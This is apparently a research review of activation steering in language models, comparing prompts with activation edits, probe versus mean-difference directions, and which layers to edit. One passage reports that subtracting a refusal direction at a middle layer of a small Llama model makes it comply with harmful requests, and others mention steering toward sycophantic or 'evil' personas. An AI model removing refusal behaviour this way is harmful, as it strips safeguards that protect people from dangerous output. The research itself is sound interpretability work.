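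The objection matters more when a request conflicts with what the model has learned. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, compared prompts and edits on five tasks in four Qwen and OLMo models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Prompts did well at controlling sentiment and politeness, and at making models put the final answer to a maths problem in a box. Edits did better at making models refuse harmful requests and at making them write the maths answer in plain text. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to box their answers, so a prompt for plain text has to overcome that tendency. This explanation fits the results, but they didn't test it separately.

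Edits outperformed prompts in other studies too. Bas and Novak's vectors raised hallucination scores by over 60 points more than prompts did. Heyman and Vandeputte trained edits at all layers to imitate prompts, then compared the two on evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas. At equal coherence, the edits scored 83.9 and the prompts 71.6 on Qwen2.5-7B, but the edits led by only about a point on two Llama models. The edits may have outperformed the prompts they imitated because they were trained only on answers in which prompting had worked.

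### What a prompt changes inside the model

Another reply is that a prompt can't isolate one internal variable. Asking a model to be sycophantic may change its tone, its vocabulary and its guess about who is asking, so the result can't show which internal change mattered.

Heyman and Vandeputte measured how five instructions with the same meaning changed Llama-3.2-3B's activations. From layer 10 onward, the activations differed more between these instructions than between a prompt and the edit trained to imitate it. For several formatting instructions, edits along a single direction could hardly reproduce the prompt's effect on the activations.

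The difference between prompts and edits is not absolute, though. Zhu and Zhu prove that an edit to one token can sometimes have exactly the same effect on an attention head as adding a word to the prompt. A head outputs a weighted average of vectors called values, one for each token it can read. Suppose the last token has weight a₁ and value v₁, and an added word would have weight a₂ and value v₂. One edited token can replace both if it has

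weight = a₁ + a₂

value = (a₁v₁ + a₂v₂) / (a₁ + a₂)

where the weights are the ones before the head scales them to sum to 1. Moving the token's activation part of the way toward the added word's gives the right value. The edit then needs a direction that changes the weight without changing the value, and the proof assumes that one exists. The result covers one head in one layer, with everything else fixed, and in experiments the match generally got worse as the prompt grew longer.

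An edit doesn't automatically isolate a variable either. Orgad and colleagues want evidence that the edit changes the intended behaviour and leaves unrelated behaviours alone. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) adds more controls. One is activation patching from a run on the correct prompt, which tests whether the patched activation is enough to produce the answer. Another shrinks the steering vector to the size of the change a real prompt causes, to rule out effects that only an unnaturally large edit would have.

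Basu and colleagues' experiment shows why such controls matter. Their edits to hazard concepts in Steerling-8B produced 17 corrections, which might have looked like evidence that those concepts affect the model's decisions if edits to random concepts had not produced 26. Failed edits are also hard to interpret, since the SAE result could reflect a bad dictionary, a weak edit or features that the model doesn't use. An edit used as a test doesn't have to beat prompting, but it requires much better controls than a demonstration does.

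### Combining edits with prompts and readings

People don't have to choose between the two methods. Heyman and Vandeputte asked four models to follow formatting instructions, with and without an additional edit at one layer whose strength varied by token. A script checked whether each answer complied:

| Model | Compliance: prompt only | Compliance: prompt and edit | Coherence: prompt only | Coherence: prompt and edit |
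|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 72.5% | 89.8% | 84.6 | 82.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 66.8% | 83.2% | 88.6 | 84.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 61.8% | 85.5% | 81.5 | 75.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.7% | 93.1% | 94.8 | 94.6 |

This is good evidence that adding an edit to a prompt can work better than the prompt alone. Even a constant vector that didn't help Phi-3-mini on its own raised compliance to 78.9% when combined with the prompt. But only the edits were derived from examples of successful answers, and fine-tuning on the same examples might have helped as much.

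An edit can also wait for a reading. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) describes Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), which uses one vector c to recognise a situation and another, v, to change the behaviour. In simplified form,

h′ = h + αv if the similarity between h and c exceeds a threshold, and h′ = h otherwise.

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) adapts the strength to the input instead. According to *GAPS* (2026), it does this using a trained probe's output. *GAPS* itself adapts the edit separately for each coordinate of the activation. In principle, such edits have no effect when nothing needs changing, and they don't rely on the model to recognise the situation and act on it. In the hazard task, a probe could have triggered the edit only on messages it classified as hazards, but Basu and colleagues didn't try this.

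The advantage of triggered edits over prompting still rests mostly on argument. A prompt can also state a condition, such as "if the message mentions an overdose, tell the patient to call for help". *GAPS* and *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* present their methods as improvements on other edits, so it remains unclear whether a triggered edit would work better than such an instruction.

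## Whether the direction that reads a concept best also writes it best

Unlike Conditional Activation Steering, most edits based on probes use the same vector for reading and writing, on the assumption that one direction suits both. AxBench's probes detected concepts well but steered poorly, which gave a reason to doubt this. In November 2026, Sadeghi and Becker tested the assumption directly in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. In all three models, the best steering directions lay closer to the difference in means than the best probes did.

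### How a classifier tilts

Suppose activations have two coordinates, and each coordinate is on average 1 higher on texts with a concept than on other texts. The mean difference is then Δμ = (1, 1). Within each group of texts, the first coordinate has a variance of 4 and the second has a variance of 0.25. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, the covariance matrix within each group is Σ = diag(4, 0.25).

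A difference of 1 is hard to detect in the first coordinate, where examples typically lie about 2 from their group's average. It is easy to detect in the second, where they typically lie about 0.5 away. A good classifier should therefore rely mostly on the second coordinate, and the Fisher discriminant does:

w = Σ⁻¹Δμ = (1/4, 1/0.25) = (0.25, 4)

If both groups follow Gaussian distributions with the same covariance, no other score separates them better. The usual measure of separation is the AUROC, the detection score from AxBench, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. For Gaussian groups,

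AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), with d′ = (w · Δμ) / √(wᵀΣw)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and d′ is the gap between the groups' average scores divided by the spread of scores within a group. Along the discriminant, the gap is 4.25 and the spread is 2.06, which gives an AUROC of about 0.93. Along the mean difference the spread is the same but the gap is only 2, and the AUROC is about 0.75.

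The cosine between the two directions is also 0.75. A push of length 1 along the discriminant moves the second coordinate by almost 1 and the first by only 0.06. How much this matters depends on what the later layers do:

- If they respond to the sum of both coordinates, the push has 75% of the effect of an equally long push along the mean difference.
- If they respond only to the second coordinate, it has 141% of the effect.
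- If they respond only to the first, it has 9%.

The covariance describes how texts differ and contains no information about what later layers read. So the best reading direction can be a poor writing direction, but only an experiment can show whether it is one in a particular model.

### Filters and patterns

Brain researchers dealt with the same problem earlier. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes two kinds of vector. A filter extracts a signal from the data, and a pattern describes how the data change when the signal changes. A surgeon deciding where to remove tissue needs to know where a brain function originates, while someone communicating with a patient through brain signals only needs an accurate readout.

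*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) applies the distinction to language models. In that paper, the pattern is the best linear predictor of the activation from the concept, and the filter is the best linear predictor of the concept from the activation. The filter is proportional to Σ⁻¹ times the pattern, so the two generally point the same way only if activations vary equally in every direction. Multiplying a filter by the covariance Σ recovers the pattern, as *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) shows for the Fisher discriminant. In the example, multiplying the filter (0.25, 4) by Σ gives back the pattern (1, 1). In an SAE, the encoder acts as a filter and the decoder as a pattern.

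A filter can even give weight to a coordinate that contains nothing about the concept. Suppose a concept raises only the first coordinate, while unrelated noise raises both by the same amount. Subtracting the second coordinate from the first cancels the noise, so the best filter is (1, −1), as in a toy example from *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017). Adding this vector to an activation would also change something unrelated to the concept, as in the earlier example with "cat" and "happy". If the noise raised the second coordinate twice as much as the first, the best filter would be (1, −0.5), even though the concept's direction had not changed.

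The distinction also matters for deleting a concept. In the two-group example, deleting each activation's component along the discriminant leaves the group averages about 0.94 apart, almost entirely in the first coordinate, where another classifier can still detect the concept. Deleting the component along the mean difference makes the averages equal. This may be one reason Elazar and colleagues had to keep training classifiers and deleting their directions until none could detect a grammatical property.

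### Several directions for one concept

In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) use the term "predict/control discrepancy" for the mismatch between the vector that best predicts behaviour and the one that best steers it. Several groups had already reported this mismatch. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues, and separately Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, compared trained probes with the mean difference and found that the mean difference could steer better. But they compared only these two fixed directions, so they did not show whether a direction in between would steer better still.

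Wattenberg and Viégas suggest a cause that has nothing to do with covariance. Attention moves information between tokens, so a model may represent the same concept along several directions. Suppose a layer adds a transformed copy of the previous token's activation to each token's own:

tᵢ′ = tᵢ + A · tᵢ₋₁

If v is the direction for toxic content, then after this layer v represents toxicity in the current token and Av represents toxicity in the previous one. A probe trained on harmless words that follow toxic ones would learn Av. If the model's next word depends mainly on v, subtracting Av will have little effect, even if the probe is accurate.

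Wattenberg and Viégas offer this as a hypothetical case. If it occurs, switching from a probe to the mean difference wouldn't help, because a mean difference computed at the same harmless word would also point along Av.

### Testing the directions in between

Sadeghi and Becker tested a continuous family of directions, each scaled to length 1:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

I is the identity matrix, so λ adds the same amount to every coordinate's variance. A small λ largely preserves the relative differences between variances and gives a direction suited to classification, while a very large λ makes those differences negligible and gives the mean difference. λ is measured in units of τ, the average variance per coordinate. In the two-coordinate example, τ is 2.125, and λ = τ gives a direction with an AUROC of 0.86 and a cosine of 0.91 with the mean difference. The real activations had more coordinates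 than there were examples, so Σ has no inverse and the family does not quite reach the Fisher discriminant.

They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B, and edited each model a little before its middle layer. For truthfulness, the probe had to separate true from false answers in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer wrongly. The steering effect was the change in the log-likelihood gap between the true answer and the most likely false one. For sentiment, the probe had to classify Yelp reviews by sentiment. The steering effect was the change in the log-odds that the model would continue "Overall, the experience was" with one of eight positive words rather than one of eight negative ones.

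Comparing pushes of equal length would be unfair if the model is more sensitive to some directions than to others. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compare directions at an equal side effect, measured on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia:

K = average of KL( next-token probabilities before the edit ‖ after the edit )

K is zero if the edit changes no predictions on these sentences. For small edits, K grows with the square of the edit's strength, so doubling the strength roughly quadruples the side effect. They tested six strengths for each direction and interpolated to a common K between 0.001 and 0.003 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). This makes the comparison fairer, but K covers only next-token predictions on neutral text, so two edits with the same K could still do different amounts of damage to an answer or a long passage.

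The table gives the λ values at which probing and steering worked best. It also gives the steering effects of the direction at λ = τ and of the best intermediate direction, each divided by the effect of the mean difference. The best intermediate direction was chosen on one half of the held-out data and tested on the other.

| Concept | Model | Best probing | Best steering | Effect at λ = τ | Effect of best intermediate direction |
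|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | τ to 3τ | 316τ | 0.21 | 1.01 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | τ | 100τ to 316τ | 0.25 | 1.10 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.3τ to τ | 32τ | 0.64 | 1.07 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 3τ | 32τ | 0.76 | 1.31 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 0.79 | 1.56 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | τ | 10τ to 32τ | 1.00 | 1.27 |

The best probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. Gemma's mean differences barely read the concepts (0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment) but still steered the model.

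A simple calculation explains most of this. It assumes that only the part of a push that points along the mean difference affects the model's behaviour. A direction's effect relative to the mean difference is then its cosine with the mean difference, multiplied by how much harder the model can be pushed along it before reaching the same side effect. Near the probe end of the family, the cosines were only 0.25 to 0.46, and the model could be pushed 1.3 to 1.5 times as hard, which was too little to make up for the low cosines. The predicted curves correlated with the measured ones at 0.91 to 1.00, but they were too low for sentiment in Llama and Qwen, where the rest of the push seems to have helped too.

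### What held up and what did not

The gap between probing and steering was stable across layers. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the experiment at ten depths in each model, and the best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. The exception was truthfulness at the earliest layer tested in Llama, where the mean difference didn't steer. They compared groups of directions that were statistically indistinguishable from the best. The probing and steering groups could overlap, but in 55 of the 59 cases they didn't. All 60 combinations come from three models and two datasets, so they amount to far fewer than 60 independent tests.

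The advantage of intermediate directions over the mean difference was much less stable. For sentiment, the advantage was 27 to 56%, but the probe's input included up to 120 words of each review, while the steering prompts contained only the first 24 words and the closing phrase. When both used the same text, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell to 31% in Qwen. The direction at λ = τ also got worse for sentiment, producing 22 to 54% of the mean difference's effect.

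The result for truthfulness in Gemma was the opposite. When the steering prompts left out the instruction that had preceded each question, the direction at λ = τ steered 30% better than the mean difference, and the best intermediate direction steered 87% better. These gaps arose mainly because the mean difference had lost about two thirds of its effect. The mean difference is therefore a reasonable default for steering, but not reliably the best choice.

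### Carrying a direction to another model

Reading and writing directions also need different treatment when a researcher moves them between models. Suppose a matrix M and a constant b approximately convert model A's activations into model B's:

h_B ≈ M·h_A + b

Changing A's activation by δ then changes B's by Mδ, so a steering direction v for A becomes Mv for B. A probe for B must give B's activations the same scores that the original probe w gives the corresponding activations in A. If N is the matrix that converts B's activations back into A's, the probe for B is Nᵀw.

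Sadeghi and Becker fitted these matrices on neutral text, without concept labels. Gemma's mean-difference vectors, mapped through M, steered Llama and Qwen 62 to 81% as well as those models' own mean-difference vectors. The same Gemma vectors had almost no effect when converted as if they were probes.

Across 12 transfers, probes kept 81 to 91% of the target probe's AUROC above chance, while mean differences kept 44 to 93% of the target's steering effect. The probe kept the larger share in 11 of the 12. This suggests that directions for reading a concept transfer between models better than directions for writing it, but the evidence is weak. Nine transfers were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. AUROC also overstates how much probes keep when scores are near its ceiling. Measured by d′, probes kept 65 to 79%, and the larger share in only nine of the 12. The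 matrices fitted the concept texts less well than neutral text, which may explain some of the lost steering effect.

### Steering toward "I don't know"

In another experiment, Sadeghi and Becker asked the models 4,000 factual questions and allowed them to reply "I don't know". Each model answered every question once by always choosing the most likely token and five more times by sampling. If none of the six answers was correct, Sadeghi and Becker called the first an uncertain error when at most two of the five samples repeated it, and a confident error when at least four did.

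The steering vector was the mean activation on questions with no correct answer among the six, minus the mean on the other questions. Abstentions made up 68 to 92% of the first group, so the vector mostly represents whether the model will decline to answer. Adding it changed the rate of abstention by these percentage points:

| Model | Uncertain errors | Confident errors | Correct answers | Uncertain errors, random direction |
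|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | +44 | +5 | +7 | +7 |
| Qwen | +30 | +4 | +3 | +9 |
| Gemma | +18 | +2 | +1 | +1 |

The edit rarely produced the right answer. When the first answer was wrong but one of the samples was correct, it corrected 3 to 11% of errors, about as many as a random direction. The probe direction raised abstention on uncertain errors by 32 points in Llama, but in Qwen and Gemma it did about as well as the mean difference (28 and 18 points). The choice between reading and writing directions therefore mattered much less for this concept.

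Sadeghi and Becker also used each vector for the job it does best. The probe selected the questions, and they added the mean difference only to those. They wanted this to keep at least 80% of the new abstentions on uncertain errors while losing at most half as many correct answers. Only Qwen met both targets. However, in all three models, the selective edit produced more abstentions on uncertain errors than a weaker edit that was applied to every question and lost the same number of correct answers (29 points against 25 in Llama, 25 against 12 in Qwen, and 17 against 15 in Gemma).

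### Trained probes and the case for them

Sadeghi and Becker computed their directions from a formula instead of training logistic probes. The two methods are closely related in theory, since logistic regression finds the Fisher discriminant when it has unlimited data from two Gaussian groups that share a covariance. Real probes usually have so few training examples that some direction separates the two groups perfectly. A probe with almost no penalty on its weights then approaches the maximum-margin direction, which keeps the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. With a very heavy penalty, it approaches the mean difference.

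A trained probe may therefore be close to the mean difference or far from it, depending on the data and the penalty. Researchers found cosines of 0.80 to 0.99 between the two for honesty and compassion, which fits this. Sadeghi and Becker's results show that choosing a direction for its accuracy can make steering worse, but they don't show that every logistic probe steers badly or explain why AxBench's probes did.

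Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, argue for probe directions. They train logistic probes and choose the penalty that gives the best accuracy on held-out examples. Across six models and six datasets, their probes averaged 86.6% accuracy at the best layer, about four points more than the mean difference. They also wanted directions that stay the same when the training data change slightly. When they repeatedly dropped a fifth of the examples, the probe directions had a typical cosine of 0.90 with each other, but the mean differences were more stable, at 0.99.

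To steer, Gao and colleagues calculate the strength that brings the probe's own probability to a target p₀, such as 0.9999:

α = (log(p₀/(1 − p₀)) − current score) / ‖w‖

They report a 100% success rate on all four datasets for edits both toward and away from the concept. But this measures only whether the edited activation reaches the target probability, which the formula guarantees regardless of what the model writes.

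Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee good text, so they also had a language model judge film reviews without telling it which method had produced them. On a scale from 1 to 10, the strength of the target sentiment rose from 1.74 without steering to 2.88 with their probe and 2.14 with Gaussian Concept Subspace, a rival method that represents a concept as a distribution of directions. The two methods' reviews differed little in quality. These scores come from the 160 of 300 cases in which every method produced a valid output. They are evidence that a probe direction can steer, though only weakly in this test. The steering comparison did not include the mean difference, so the results don't show whether it writes better than the probe.

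Gao and colleagues' method may also produce vectors better suited to reading than to writing. They tune the penalty, which plays a role similar to λ in Sadeghi and Becker's family, for accuracy alone. They also divide each coordinate by its standard deviation before training. Because of this scaling, even with an extremely heavy penalty, the final vector would approach the mean difference with each coordinate divided by its variance, which still gives less weight to coordinates that vary widely than the mean difference does.

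### Good readers that push the wrong way

A mean difference can fail too, sometimes by having the opposite of the intended effect. Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, computed mean differences for the outputs of individual attention heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. In every model, for each of five concepts including refusal and truthfulness, they found vectors that read the concept well but made the model express it less when added. One vector in Qwen detected wealth-seeking with an AUROC of 0.97, but adding more of it made the model favour wealth-seeking answers less.

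Torop and colleagues selected the three strongest such vectors for each model and concept, so their results show that inverted vectors exist but not how common they are. These vectors read the concept well yet backfire on average, whereas earlier researchers had seen edits backfire on a minority of prompts, mostly with vectors that read the concept poorly.

Torop and colleagues also found a way to detect the problem without generating any text. They add the vector to one head and check how the concept readings of later heads change. An ordinary vector tends to raise those readings, and an inverted one tends to lower them. They tested 90 vectors, half of them inverted, and correctly classified 82% by the sign of the average change.

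Torop and colleagues then applied this check to Inference-Time Intervention (Li et al., 2023), which adds mean differences to the heads that read a concept best. Reversing the vectors that failed the check improved the results in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%. They do not explain the three exceptions, which were all in Qwen.

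## Why success depends on the layer

A direction with the right sign can still fail if a researcher adds it at the wrong layer. An edit's effect depends on how much of the model's computation is still to come, and the equation for the residual stream shows why. If someone adds a vector δ after layer l, the total change in the final activation is

δ + Σ [ blockₖ(edited hₖ₋₁) − blockₖ(original hₖ₋₁) ], summed over all layers k after l

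The first term is the edit itself, which the residual stream carries to the end. The second is the change it causes in the later layers' outputs. Gemma-2-2B's layers are numbered 0 to 25, so an edit after layer 5 passes through 20 more layers, while an edit after layer 24 passes through only one.

An early edit therefore depends on many later layers responding usefully, and they may process the added vector as a different concept from the one the researcher intended. Few layers remain after a late edit, so most of its effect comes directly from δ. This works well if δ points toward the words the model should output, but badly if δ represents something the model still has to process.

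Attention adds another constraint, which the equation leaves out because it follows a single token. Later tokens read information from earlier ones. Once they have read the relevant information from a word, changing that word's activation comes too late to affect them. *MicroLens* calls this point the handoff.

### Every layer of GPT-2 small

Bhalla and colleagues repeated their comparison of the tools at each layer of GPT-2 small, keeping each tool's α the same across layers. They could test only three topics (beauty, coffee and dogs) because some SAE features exist only in some layers.

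Lens edits succeeded much more often in the later layers, as one would expect given that they point toward output words. Steering vectors improved modestly with depth. The layer made little difference for probes and SAEs, except at the very beginning and end of the model.

But raising α a lot made the lenses and steering vectors succeed at earlier layers, until nearly every edit succeeded at every layer. An early lens edit can therefore work if strong enough. In *MicroLens*, the logit lens pushes had the same norm as the activation, and they also worked from early layers.

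The near-perfect success rates probably overstate what strong early edits can do, because an output counts as a success if it contains the topic's word. The normalised edit distance also varied between layers even when α was constant, so some of the apparent effect of depth may come from differences in edit strength. Bhalla and colleagues conclude that users have to tune the strength separately for each tool, model and layer, which makes all of these tools harder to use.

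### The Linear Accessibility Profile

Searching every layer is slow, so in April 2026 Billa proposed a way to predict the right one without making any edits. The Linear Accessibility Profile starts from a set of prompts that each have a one-token answer, such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday," with the answer "Thursday". It then measures how often the logit lens already gives that answer at each layer:

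A_lin(l) = (number of prompts whose top token under W_U · norm(hₗ) is the correct answer) / N

where N is the number of prompts. This requires no training, and Billa estimates that it costs about a thirtieth as much as trying an edit at every layer of a 32-layer model.

A second measure, A_mlp, is the accuracy of a small neural network that corrects the activation before the unembedding matrix reads it. The two measures define three regimes:

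- If A_mlp is low, the model has not yet represented the answer, and no edit at that layer should work.
- If A_mlp is high but A_lin is low, the answer is present in a form that the unembedding matrix can't read. Adding a difference in means should fail.
- If A_lin is high, the answer is already in the output's format, and adding a difference in means should work.

In Gemma-2-2B, all five main prompt sets (arithmetic, geography, sequences, word forms and analogies) were in the second regime at layer 15, with A_mlp above 0.7 and A_lin at zero. A_lin then rose sharply between layers 18 and 24. In Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, A_lin also stayed at zero for the first 70 to 80% of the layers.

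The second regime is the least well-supported part of this scheme. In geography, the small network reached 100% accuracy, although Gemma answered only 60% of the prompts correctly. Either Gemma encoded many answers that it didn't output, or the network learned some of them from its training prompts. Billa also suggests that SAE features might succeed in this regime because they can capture nonlinear information, but it's unclear why clamping a feature would avoid the problem, since it still adds a multiple of one fixed direction.

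The profile includes a third measure, λ, for how sensitive the output is to a small random change at each layer. With f for the rest of the model and ε for a random vector of length 1,

λ(l) = average of ‖f(hₗ + αε) − f(hₗ)‖ / α, with α = 0.01 · ‖hₗ‖

Edits generally had less effect where λ was high (a correlation of −0.71). Billa concludes that the activations there are unstable, which would be direct evidence that later layers distort early edits. That would be a natural reading if λ fell steadily toward the output, but for arithmetic it fell from 1,038 at layer 18 to 415 at layer 24, then jumped to 1,469 at layer 25, which has no later layers to distort an edit. Dividing by α also makes λ smaller where activations are longer, and their length generally increases with depth.

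### Predicting concepts and predicting layers

Billa first tested whether the profile predicts which concepts an edit can produce. The five main prompt sets showed almost no relationship, because they differed in format and number of possible answers. Billa therefore built 25 concept families that were more uniform, 24 of which gave usable results. Each family has two possible answers, such as "Europe" and "Asia", with about 22 items per answer in the same few templates. The edit adds the difference in means between the two answers, and Billa measured its effect as the rise in the target answer's probability.

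Across these families, the highest A_lin at any layer correlated with the largest effect at any layer at 0.86 in Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-1.5B, 0.90 in Qwen-7B and 0.91 in Llama-8B. Some of the results for Gemma were:

| Possible answers | Highest A_lin | Largest rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| he, she | 0.495 | 0.151 |
| plant, animal | 0.489 | 0.038 |
| Europe, Asia | 0.411 | 0.198 |
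| even, odd | 0.265 | 0.006 |
| solid, liquid | 0.210 | 0.146 |
| hot, cold | 0.108 | 0.024 |
| round, flat | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| ancient, modern | 0.000 | 0.000 |

Much of the correlation comes from families in which the lens detects no signal and the edit has no effect. Among families with an A_lin above 0.1, the correlation falls to about 0.5 in Gemma and Pythia but stays between 0.84 and 0.93 in the other three models. The profile is therefore good for ruling out concepts on which the edit is unlikely to work, but in some models it only roughly predicts how well the edit works on the rest.

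The exceptions help explain why the edit works. When Billa applied the unembedding matrix to the edit vector, the target word usually scored highly for families that responded well. The target ranked first for "solid, liquid" and third for "Europe, Asia". For "even, odd", it ranked below 13,000th, so the vector separated the two groups of prompts without pointing toward the target word.

The evidence that A_lin predicts the best layer is weaker. Across the 26 layers of Gemma and the five main sets of prompts, A_lin correlated with the effect of an edit at 0.78. But both rise toward the end of the model, and any two quantities that do so would correlate. Controlling for depth reduced the correlation to 0.51, though the size of the drop is approximate because the two figures use different kinds of correlation. For geography alone, the correlation after this control was 0.37 and not statistically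 significant.

Billa also compared several rules for choosing a layer. The table shows how much the edit raised the target's probability under each one:

| Prompts | Best layer, by full search | Highest A_lin, ignoring the last layer | Always the second-to-last layer | Most accurate trained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequences | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.004 |
| Word forms | 0.244 | 0.243 | 0.243 | not tested |
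| Analogies | 0.149 | 0.149 | 0.149 | not tested |
| Arithmetic | 0.130 | 0.130 | 0.120 | 0.113 |
| Geography | 0.084 | 0.084 | 0.066 | 0.034 |

The trained probe, a logistic regression, classified answers with over 93% accuracy at every layer, so its accuracy gave almost no information about where to edit. Choosing a layer by probe accuracy led to a nearly useless layer for sequences and a good one for arithmetic, which may have been luck.

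Using A_lin to choose the layer worked almost perfectly, but always using the second-to-last layer did nearly as well. For one-word answers in this model, most of the benefit comes from editing a late layer. The results for word forms and analogies are also fragile, because their edit vectors came from only four prompts with the target answer for word forms and three for analogies.

The tuned lens detected answers earlier than the logit lens, but it was not consistently better for choosing layers. The layers selected with it gave only 8% of the best available effect for analogies and 47% for sequences. For geography, it identified the best layer, while the logit lens identified the last layer unless Billa excluded that layer.

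All of these tests added the difference in means without scaling it. Bhalla and colleagues found that stronger edits succeed at earlier layers, so some of Gemma's middle layers might also respond to a larger multiple of that difference.

Refusal followed a different pattern from one-word answers. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which has 16 layers, subtracting a refusal direction had no effect at layer 0, was already effective at layer 8, and made the model comply with harmful requests at layer 13. The model can refuse in many different words, so the refusal direction may not need to match any particular output token.

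### Function vectors

A function vector represents a task, such as naming a country's capital, rather than any particular answer. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) builds one by running a model on 15 questions, both with five worked examples of the task before each question and without them. The function vector is the mean activation at the last token with examples minus the mean without. Adding it to the model's activations on a question without examples should make the model behave as if it had seen them. Nadaf tested this on 12 tasks in base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, using eight phrasings of each task.

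In the most striking result, a function vector added at layer 4 of the base Llama model, 28 layers before the end, produced the right capital 88% of the time with the best phrasing. On the same task without the vector, the correct answer was among the logit lens's top ten tokens for at most 5.6% of prompts at any layer.

Nadaf counted steering as successful when its average accuracy exceeded 10%, and the lens as successful when the right answer was among its top ten tokens more than 10% of the time. Of the 72 combinations of task and model, both methods succeeded in 58, only steering in 10, only the lens in 3, and neither in 1.

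The best layer for function vectors is typically later than layer 4. It averaged between 11 and 13 of 32 in the Llama and Mistral models, and about 21 of 42 in Gemma. Even so, where both methods worked, the best layer for the edit was typically 12 layers before the first layer at which the answer could be read with the lens.

### Whether the two results conflict

These results seem to conflict with Billa's mostly because the vectors represent different things. One set of edits worked only at layers where the lens could decode the answer, while the other worked at much earlier layers.

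Billa's vectors each separate one answer from the others. For sequences, the "November" vector is the mean activation on prompts with that answer minus the mean on the other prompts. It has to make the model output "November" whatever the prompt, so it helps if the vector already points toward that word.

A function vector can't work this way. Nadaf adds the same vector to a question about France and a question about Japan, and the model has to answer "Paris" to one and "Tokyo" to the other. The vector can make the model name a capital, but later layers still have to find the right one. This explains why function vectors work best when added at fairly early layers, and why applying the unembedding matrix to them gave mostly meaningless fragments such as "deo" and "aber", even for vectors that steered with over 90% accuracy.

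The low lens readings are less surprising given that they come from prompts without the function vector. On those prompts, the base Llama model named the right capital 8% of the time, compared with 84% when given five examples. A base model often doesn't treat such a prompt as a question. In one of Billa's examples, Gemma continued "The capital of England is" with "a city of contrasts". At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own prediction, so it can't show an answer that the model isn't about to write.

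Billa's data show the same pattern. The best A_lin ranged from 0.47 to 0.95 across the five main sets on prompts that Gemma answered correctly, compared with 0.00 to 0.17 on prompts it got wrong.

Nadaf also applied the lens after adding the function vector. Even then, for capitals in the base Llama model, the right answer was among the top ten tokens for at most 7.8% of prompts at every later layer. Nadaf takes this as evidence that the vector works through channels the lens doesn't detect, such as changes in attention.

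A difference in scoring seems at least as likely an explanation. The lens had to find the first token of the answer at one position, while a steered output counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in its first five tokens. At the last layer, the lens's output is the same as the model's prediction, so the lens would have found the capital there if the model had written it immediately. The model may often have written a space, a quotation mark or a word such as "the" first. Searching over many layers and strengths and reporting the best combination for each phrasing also raised the steering scores.

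A simplified tuned lens, which could only rescale and shift each coordinate, recovered little of the missing information. A small neural network did better, decoding the answer in 5 of the 10 cases where only steering had succeeded. To check that it hadn't merely learned which answers were common, Nadaf trained an identical network on shuffled answers as a control. For object colours, the original network seemed accurate, but the control did at least as well.

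Billa predicts that a difference in means will fail wherever the logit lens can't read the concept, but function vectors, which are also differences in means, succeed in some of these cases. The prediction seems sound for edits meant to produce a particular word, but it doesn't extend to edits that change which task the model performs.

### A handoff in the middle of a question

A two-step question shows this difference within a single prompt. *MicroLens* gave Gemma-3-4B prompts such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". To answer "Austin", the model first has to work out "Texas", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. For cities outside the U.S., the missing step is a country. The experiments used only the questions that the model answered correctly, which were 25 of the 46 about U.S. cities and 30 of the 51 about cities elsewhere.

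At the token "Dallas", the J-lens could read "Texas" from layer 6 of 34. At the last token of the prompt, it could read "Texas" from layer 23 and "Austin" from layer 26. A reading alone can't show which copy of "Texas" the model uses, so the next step was to replace it with "California" at each place and see whether the answer changed to "Sacramento":

| Edit | U.S. questions | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
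| Swap the state or country at the city token, J-lens directions | 92% | 98% |
| The same swap with logit lens directions | 38% | 25% |
| Swap the city itself at the city token | 65% | 85% |
| Swap the state or country at the last token | at most 8% | at most 22% |

The successful swaps used layer 21 for the U.S. questions and layer 18 for the others. Random edits never worked. The swaps worked about as often as copying the whole activation from a question about a city in the new state, which suggests that they changed nearly everything in the activation that affected the answer.

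Copying whole activations also showed the layer at which information passes from "Dallas" to the last token. Replacing the activation at "Dallas" with one from a question about Oakland changed the answer up to layer 24 and had no effect from layer 25. Replacing the activation at the last token had no effect up to layer 24 and changed the answer from layer 25. By layer 25, the model had already moved the information needed for the answer to the last token, so edits to "Dallas" no longer affected the answer.

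Yet swapping one U.S. state for another at the last token rarely worked at any layer, even though the lens could decode "Texas" there. On the Dallas question, the swap made the model answer "California" instead of using the new state to find a capital. The same word can therefore be a reasoning step at one token and the answer at another.

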